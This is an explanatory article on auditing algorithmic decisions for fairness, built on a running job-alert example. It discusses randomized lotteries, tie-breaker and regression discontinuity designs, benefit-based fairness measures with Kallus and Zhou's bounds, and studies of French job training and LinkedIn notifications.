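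Yang and colleagues also consider cheaper treatments, such as a very small loan or an internship. These give noisier information, since someone may repay a small loan but default on a large one. For job alerts, a quiet badge on the app might replace a push message. But the auditor would then be measuring responses to the badge, and if B's members check the app less often than A's, the badge could show a gap that a push message would not.

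Scholarship programs have used a related approach, the tie-breaker design, which goes back at least to 1969. The top candidates get the treatment, the bottom ones don't, and a lottery decides for the rest. *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (2018) analyzes the version in which everyone in the middle has a 50% chance of treatment. Widening the middle band makes estimates of the treatment's effect more precise, but fewer of the highest-scoring candidates get the treatment.

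*A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (Li and Owen, 2022) adds the condition that nobody should have a lower chance of treatment than someone with a lower score. The best design can then be simple, with one probability below some score and a higher one above it. The 385-alert experiment meets the condition, since candidates at 0.4 have a 38.5% chance of an alert in a single week, those at 0.5 have a 61.5% chance, and everyone above 0.5 is certain to get one.

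### Objections

The main objection is that the institution uses some people to learn about others, sending them messages they don't want or giving them loans they can't repay. Keeping the probability of random treatment small reduces the number of people affected, and sampling near the cutoff limits the harm to each. In the equal case, 60% of recipients ignore a job alert at a score of 0.4, compared with 50% at 0.5, where LinkedIn already considers the alert worth sending. People may still turn off all notifications if they get too many, so a limit on random alerts per person makes sense.

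The fixed-total version also takes alerts away from people who qualified for them. In the example, 770 candidates at 0.5 lose their alert. Taking those alerts away may be harder to justify than sending 770 extra ones, particularly to someone who misses a job as a result.

These replies are weaker for bail or medical decisions. A released defendant may hurt someone, and a low probability doesn't reduce the harm to the victim. The usual answer is to exclude dangerous cases, but the auditor then learns nothing about them. If the exclusions remove more of one group than of the other, the results may also be poor evidence of how the algorithm treats either group as a whole. Existing differences between judges are a better source of evidence here, since using them doesn't require releasing anyone for an experiment.

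The burden can also fall unequally, because a small group needs a higher sampling probability than a large one to reach 385 recipients in the same time. Members of the smaller group then bear more of the harm if the treatment is a tax audit or a risky loan, though they may get more opportunities if it is a job alert. Equal probabilities avoid this difference, but the experiment then has to run until the smaller group has enough recipients.

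Refusing to experiment also has a downside. In the unequal case, InstaJob sends no alerts each week to 1,000 members of B who score 0.4, though they are as likely to respond as members of A who get alerts. An experiment that could expose this seems easily worthwhile if it loses at most 77 applications. The case for granting loans at random is less clear, and depends on how much a default hurts the borrower.

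### What can go wrong

An alert that is sent may never reach its recipient. Kuaishou has to respect per-user quotas set by phone manufacturers, and Twitter had its own daily limit. If such a limit blocks a random alert, the candidate's real chance of getting one was lower than the logged probability. An alert may also arrive but go unseen. Suppose both groups would respond to 50% of the alerts they see, but group A sees 80% of its alerts and group B sees only 60%. The response rates are then 40% and 30%. If the treatment is sending an alert, that gap is real, but delivery causes it, and the fix may be to change delivery. Counting only the alerts that people saw isn't a safe correction, because people who check their phones often may also be keener to change jobs.

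People who have turned off notifications can't take part in the lottery. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) points out that users who permit notifications are more engaged than those who don't. The lottery therefore shows only how people who allow notifications respond, and the results may not apply to others with the same score.

Small groups can make the experiment impractical. If a group has 50 candidates a week with a score of 0.4 and a tenth of them get alerts, reaching 385 recipients takes 77 weeks. The auditor can raise the probability of an alert, combine neighboring score bins, or settle for detecting only large gaps. Sending repeated alerts to the same few people won't solve the problem, because their responses aren't independent.

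Competition between applicants can matter here too. If the lottery adds only a few alerts per job, the effect is small, but the experiment then measures how people who score 0.4 respond when hardly anyone else with that score gets an alert. The response rate could be lower if the cutoff were lowered for everyone. LinkedIn could test this by lowering the cutoff for a random selection of jobs.

Retraining can make the results out of date, as it does with data from an earlier cutoff. Twitter recalibrated its predictions every day because different ranking models could score the same post differently. The auditor can again regroup past candidates by their new scores. Random data have an advantage because the auditor knows each candidate's chance of an alert and can apply the same weights. This works for any new bin in which every candidate had some chance of an alert under the old rule, as long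 as people still respond as they did then. A platform that keeps a small lottery running can check whether responses have changed.

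## When fairness concerns the benefit of treatment

Outcome tests compare what candidates do after an alert, Y(1). Fairness can instead concern how much the alert changes what they do, Y(1) − Y(0). Suppose a member who searches LinkedIn every day has a 60% chance of applying for a job with an alert and 55% without one, while a member who rarely visits has a 30% chance with an alert and 2% without one. InstaJob would score the daily searcher twice as high, but the alert raises that member's chance of applying by only 5 percentage points, compared with 28 points for the rare visitor.

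This can easily happen with InstaJob, since candidates can also find the jobs without an alert. Yu and Saint-Jacques describe the opportunity an alert provides as the chance to be among the first to apply. So someone who would have applied anyway may still gain from an alert, but a yes-or-no record of applications doesn't show that gain.

### Benefit as the standard of fairness

The benefit of treatment is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) among similar candidates. Plecko and Bareinboim (2023) introduced benefit fairness in *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control*. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) describes it as the standard that people from different groups who would benefit equally from a treatment should have similar chances of getting it.

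In the running example, an alert raises the application rate by this many percentage points:

| Score | Notified? | Group A | Group B, equal case | Group B, unequal case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | No | 10 | 15 | 35 |
| 0.3 | No | 20 | 25 | 40 |
| 0.4 | No | 30 | 35 | 45 |
| 0.5 | Yes | 40 | 45 | 45 |
| 0.6 | Yes | 50 | 55 | 55 |
| 0.7 | Yes | 60 | 65 | 65 |

Each of these figures requires two response rates, but the records contain only one of them at any score. An audit of benefit is therefore missing data on both sides of the cutoff.

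Judging fairness by benefit also changes who has a complaint. In the unequal case, members of B at 0.3 fall short of the 50% response rate at the cutoff, but an alert would help them as much as it helps members of A at 0.5. By this standard, the algorithm wrongly passes over 2,000 members of B instead of 1,000.

### Comparing people on either side of the cutoff

The cutoff is the one place where the records can show the benefit, because a regression discontinuity study needs only the jump in outcomes there. In the running example, the estimated benefits are

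- group A: 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40
- group B: 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45

An outcome test has to leave out candidates below the cutoff, but this comparison can validly include them because they provide an estimate of what candidates at the cutoff would have done without an alert.

The algorithm passes the marginal outcome test, but the alert helps members of B more, so they need a larger benefit to qualify. With only six scores, this does no harm in the equal case, since everyone who gets an alert gains at least 40 points and nobody else would gain more than 35. With finer scores, it would do harm, because members of B at 0.46 would get no alert even though they would gain 41 points from one, while members of A at 0.50 would get an alert and gain 40.

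The comparison depends on continuity, meaning that neither the average outcome people would have with the treatment nor the average they would have without it changes abruptly at the cutoff (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2025, *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies*). Analysts usually fit a straight line to the outcomes on each side, using only people near the cutoff, and measure the gap between the two lines at the cutoff.

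In Cattaneo and Titiunik's main example, researchers wanted to know whether the contrast dye used in a scan harms the kidneys. Hospitals often order the scan for patients whose D-dimer level, a blood test result, is above a cutoff. Patients above the cutoff were about 60 years old on average and those below it about 50, which could distort a comparison of their kidneys. The age difference was much smaller near the cutoff, so comparing only patients there reduces the distortion from age.

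Continuity can fail if something else changes at the same score. If LinkedIn also moved a job up in the search results of everyone who scored 0.5 or more, the jump would combine the effects of the alert and the search ranking. Cattaneo and Titiunik recommend checking whether people's characteristics from before the treatment jump at the cutoff, and whether an apparent effect shows up at artificial cutoffs where the treatment doesn't change. Passing these checks doesn't prove that continuity holds.

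Repeated scoring can also mislead an audit. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) considers hospital alerts based on risk scores that staff measure many times during a stay. An alert changes the patient's care, which may change later scores. The alert may therefore affect the patient's highest score, which an analyst might use to tell whether the patient ever crossed the threshold. For the same reason, an auditor of InstaJob should use the score from the moment of each decision rather than a member's highest score over a month.

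### Estimating the benefit for each group

A fairness audit needs a separate estimate for each group. *Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Calonico, Cattaneo and colleagues, 2025) shows that estimating the groups separately requires no extra modeling assumptions when they are simple categories. The smaller samples make the estimates less precise.

Cattaneo and Palomba (2025), in *Leveraging Covariates in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, illustrate the problem using Head Start, a US anti-poverty program. In 1965, the federal government helped the 300 poorest counties apply for funding, which created a cutoff. After checking that the share of counties with at least 10,000 residents didn't jump at the cutoff, they compared the effect on child mortality between these counties and smaller ones. The reduction in mortality was statistically significant only in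 the large counties, but the difference between the two effects was not significant. Similarly, a significant benefit for A and an insignificant one for B would not show that the groups benefit differently, so the auditor has to test the difference itself.

In the running example, that difference is 5 points. An auditor comparing the averages at 0.4 and 0.5 would need about 2,000 candidates per group at each score to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

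Even a precise estimate applies only at the cutoff. B's estimated benefit is 45 points in both the equal and the unequal case, because the records are the same. At a score of 0.4, B's true benefit is 35 points in the equal case and 45 in the unequal one. To estimate the benefit at that score, the auditor would have to extrapolate from scores above the cutoff, which is always risky.

### Accurate scores, uncertain benefit

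Schools in Wisconsin use an algorithm that predicts each middle school student's chance of finishing high school on time. The state labels students high-risk if their predicted chance is low enough, and recommends that schools attend to them first. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that the algorithm sorts students well. Nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of the high-risk group.

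Whether the label helps anyone is much less clear. Using a regression discontinuity, the researchers estimated that a high-risk label instead of a moderate-risk one raised a student's chance of graduating on time by about 5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 12 points, so the label may have had no effect. The result was equally inconclusive when they looked only at non-White students or at students who qualified for free or reduced-price lunch. (The estimate measures the effect of the label, since each school decides what help to give.)

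The same study found a bias in the scores. Among students whose actual graduation rate was about 80%, the predicted chance of graduating was around 0.35 for White students and closer to 0.6 for non-White students. A school that started with the lowest scores would therefore help White students first. How much this harms non-White students depends on how much the label helps the students who receive it. If it has no effect, non-White students lose nothing in graduation rates, but if it raises the chance of graduating by 12 points, they lose a great deal.

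Liu and colleagues describe regression discontinuity as a popular way to evaluate algorithms already in use. They add that it can require extra work to record past scores, which institutions don't always keep.

### Why a trial can't show who benefits

A platform could measure the average benefit at every score by sending alerts at random below the cutoff and withholding them at random above it. But some fairness measures need the number of individuals who benefit, and even that trial would not supply it. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions*, explain why. For a yes-or-no outcome, there are four types of people:

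| Applies without an alert? | Applies with an alert? | Effect of the alert |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Causes an application |
| Yes | Yes | None |
| No | No | None |
| Yes | No | Prevents an application |

We call people in the top row beneficiaries. Nobody can observe both answers for the same person. *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) uses such types to define a rule as fair if people of the same type have the same chance of treatment, whatever their group. The types in that definition are just as unobservable.

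Kallus and Zhou study a true positive rate based on benefit, the share of a group's beneficiaries who get the treatment. Suppose a trial shows that members of A with a score of 0.5 apply 50% of the time with an alert and 10% of the time without one. If the 10% would also apply with an alert, 40% of these members are beneficiaries. If the alert instead stops all of the 10% from applying, 50% are beneficiaries, but the trial's results are the same. Kallus and Zhou prove that, in general, a trial does not identify this rate or the difference between two groups' rates.

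They get a single answer by assuming that treatment never makes anyone's outcome worse. The share of beneficiaries then equals the average benefit. If r is the share of a group that gets the treatment, t₁ the average benefit among those people, t₀ the average benefit among the rest and t the average for the whole group, then

true positive rate = r × t₁ / t

true negative rate = (1 − r) × (1 − t₀) / (1 − t)

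The true negative rate is the share of non-beneficiaries who don't get the treatment.

In the running example, 1,500 of A's 2,100 beneficiaries (71%) get an alert. For B, the figure is 1,650 of 2,400 (69%) in the equal case and 1,650 of 2,850 (58%) in the unequal case. The rates differ slightly even in the equal case, where everyone who would gain at least 40 points gets an alert and nobody else does. Kallus and Zhou point out that a gap can arise even when a rule treats exactly those people whose average benefit is high enough.

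Kallus and Zhou consider the assumption reasonable for many programs that provide something useful, such as job training. A trial could contradict it, for instance if alerts made some kind of candidate less likely to apply on average, but no trial can confirm it. Kallus and Zhou therefore also calculate bounds that allow the treatment to harm up to a chosen share of each kind of candidate. The harmed share also can't exceed the share who would apply without an alert, or the share who wouldn't apply with one.

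Let G₁ and G₀ be the numbers of beneficiaries among treated and untreated people if the treatment harms nobody, and H₁ and H₀ the largest numbers it could harm in each set. For a given average benefit, every person harmed implies one more beneficiary to balance the total. The true positive rate is therefore

- at least G₁ / (G₁ + G₀ + H₀)
- at most (G₁ + H₁) / (G₁ + H₁ + G₀)

With a trial at every score, the bounds in the running example would be:

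| Assumption | Group A | Group B, equal case | Group B, unequal case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts put nobody off | 71% | 69% | 58% |
| Alerts put off at most 5% at each score | 67% to 73% | 65% to 71% | 55% to 60% |
| No limit | 63% to 75% | 65% to 71% | 55% to 60% |

In the unequal case, B's range is below A's even with no limit, so the trial would establish a disparity without the assumption. The ranges are narrow because few people apply without an alert, so an alert can prevent few applications.

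### Job training in France

Kallus and Zhou applied their method to a French experiment that randomly assigned job seekers to a public training program, a private one or neither. They analyzed data on the roughly 7,950 people in the public program and the control group. The program raised employment by only 2.3 percentage points on average.

They trained a model on half the data to predict each person's benefit from information such as education, previous salary and reason for unemployment. On the other half, they examined what would happen if the program accepted everyone whose predicted benefit exceeded a threshold, trying many different thresholds. They repeated this with 50 random splits of the data.

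True positive rates differed little, if at all, by gender or nationality. They differed by as much as 10 percentage points by age, and among people who would benefit, older people were less likely than younger people to get a place. The predictions also seemed more likely to rank a young person who wouldn't benefit above an older person who would than to make the opposite mistake.

True negative rates may have differed by gender, nationality and age. For instance, men who would not benefit from training were more likely to get a place than women who would not. Kallus and Zhou call such a gap a "disparate benefit of the doubt", because one group gets more training that doesn't lead to jobs. People may still value the training for other reasons.

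These findings are tentative. So few people benefited that the bounds on the true positive rates were wide once the researchers allowed for some harm. The researchers also ignored regional differences in the chance of assignment and the fact that some people didn't follow their assignment. The acceptance rules were hypothetical, so the results don't show that any French agency disadvantaged older job seekers.

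### LinkedIn's notification experiment

Saint-Jacques and colleagues directly compared how much well-connected and poorly connected LinkedIn members benefited from Instant Job Notifications. In an experiment, they estimated the feature's effect separately for each group by comparing members who had it with a control group. They measured connections by network diversity, which is lower when a member's contacts mostly know one another.

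The published table shows engagement rising by 6.72% for poorly connected members and 2.66% for well-connected ones. To keep the true sizes confidential, the researchers multiplied the figures by a random number that can't be negative, so the direction of each effect is still correct. If they used the same number throughout, the effect was about 2.5 times as large for poorly connected members, but they don't say whether they did.

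A percentage increase also depends on where a group starts. At the cutoff in the running example, alerts raise A's application rate from 10% to 50%, an increase of 400%, and B's from 5% to 50%, an increase of 900%. In percentage points, the gains are 40 and 45. Saint-Jacques and colleagues do report separately that the gap in engagement narrowed, as the gap in applications did.

The experiment provides no data on how members below a cutoff respond to notifications, because LinkedIn sent these only to active job seekers whom its algorithm rated a good fit for the job. Members rated a poor fit got none, whether or not they had the feature. In the running example, a similar experiment would show an average gain of 50 points for notified members of A and 55 for notified members of B, in both the equal and the unequal case.

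### Whether benefit is the right standard

A platform that can send only a limited number of alerts has good reason to send them where they make the most difference, but doing so can penalize diligent members. A member who checks for new jobs every day has less to gain from an alert than an equally qualified member who doesn't, and so would receive fewer. Yu and Saint-Jacques's standard treats the two members alike if they would respond to an alert at the same rate.

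The people in greatest need may also not be the ones who gain most. Kallus and Zhou cite a large trial of an intensive program for very poor households, in which the long-term income of the poorest seemed to rise least. A government that cares most about the worst-off might reasonably help them anyway. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* similarly warns that benefit fairness can introduce or preserve disparities in how decisions affect different groups.

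The reason for a difference in benefit matters too. Job training might help one group less because employers discriminate against its members, or because its members want jobs for which the training is less relevant. Kallus and Zhou see the first reason as a problem and the second as possibly innocent, but the group's average benefit could be the same in both cases. If recruiters ignored B's applications, alerts would lead to fewer interviews for B, and a rule based on that benefit would send B fewer alerts. B's benefit could still be as large as A's if it were measured by applications, so an auditor has to choose which outcome to measure before comparing the groups.
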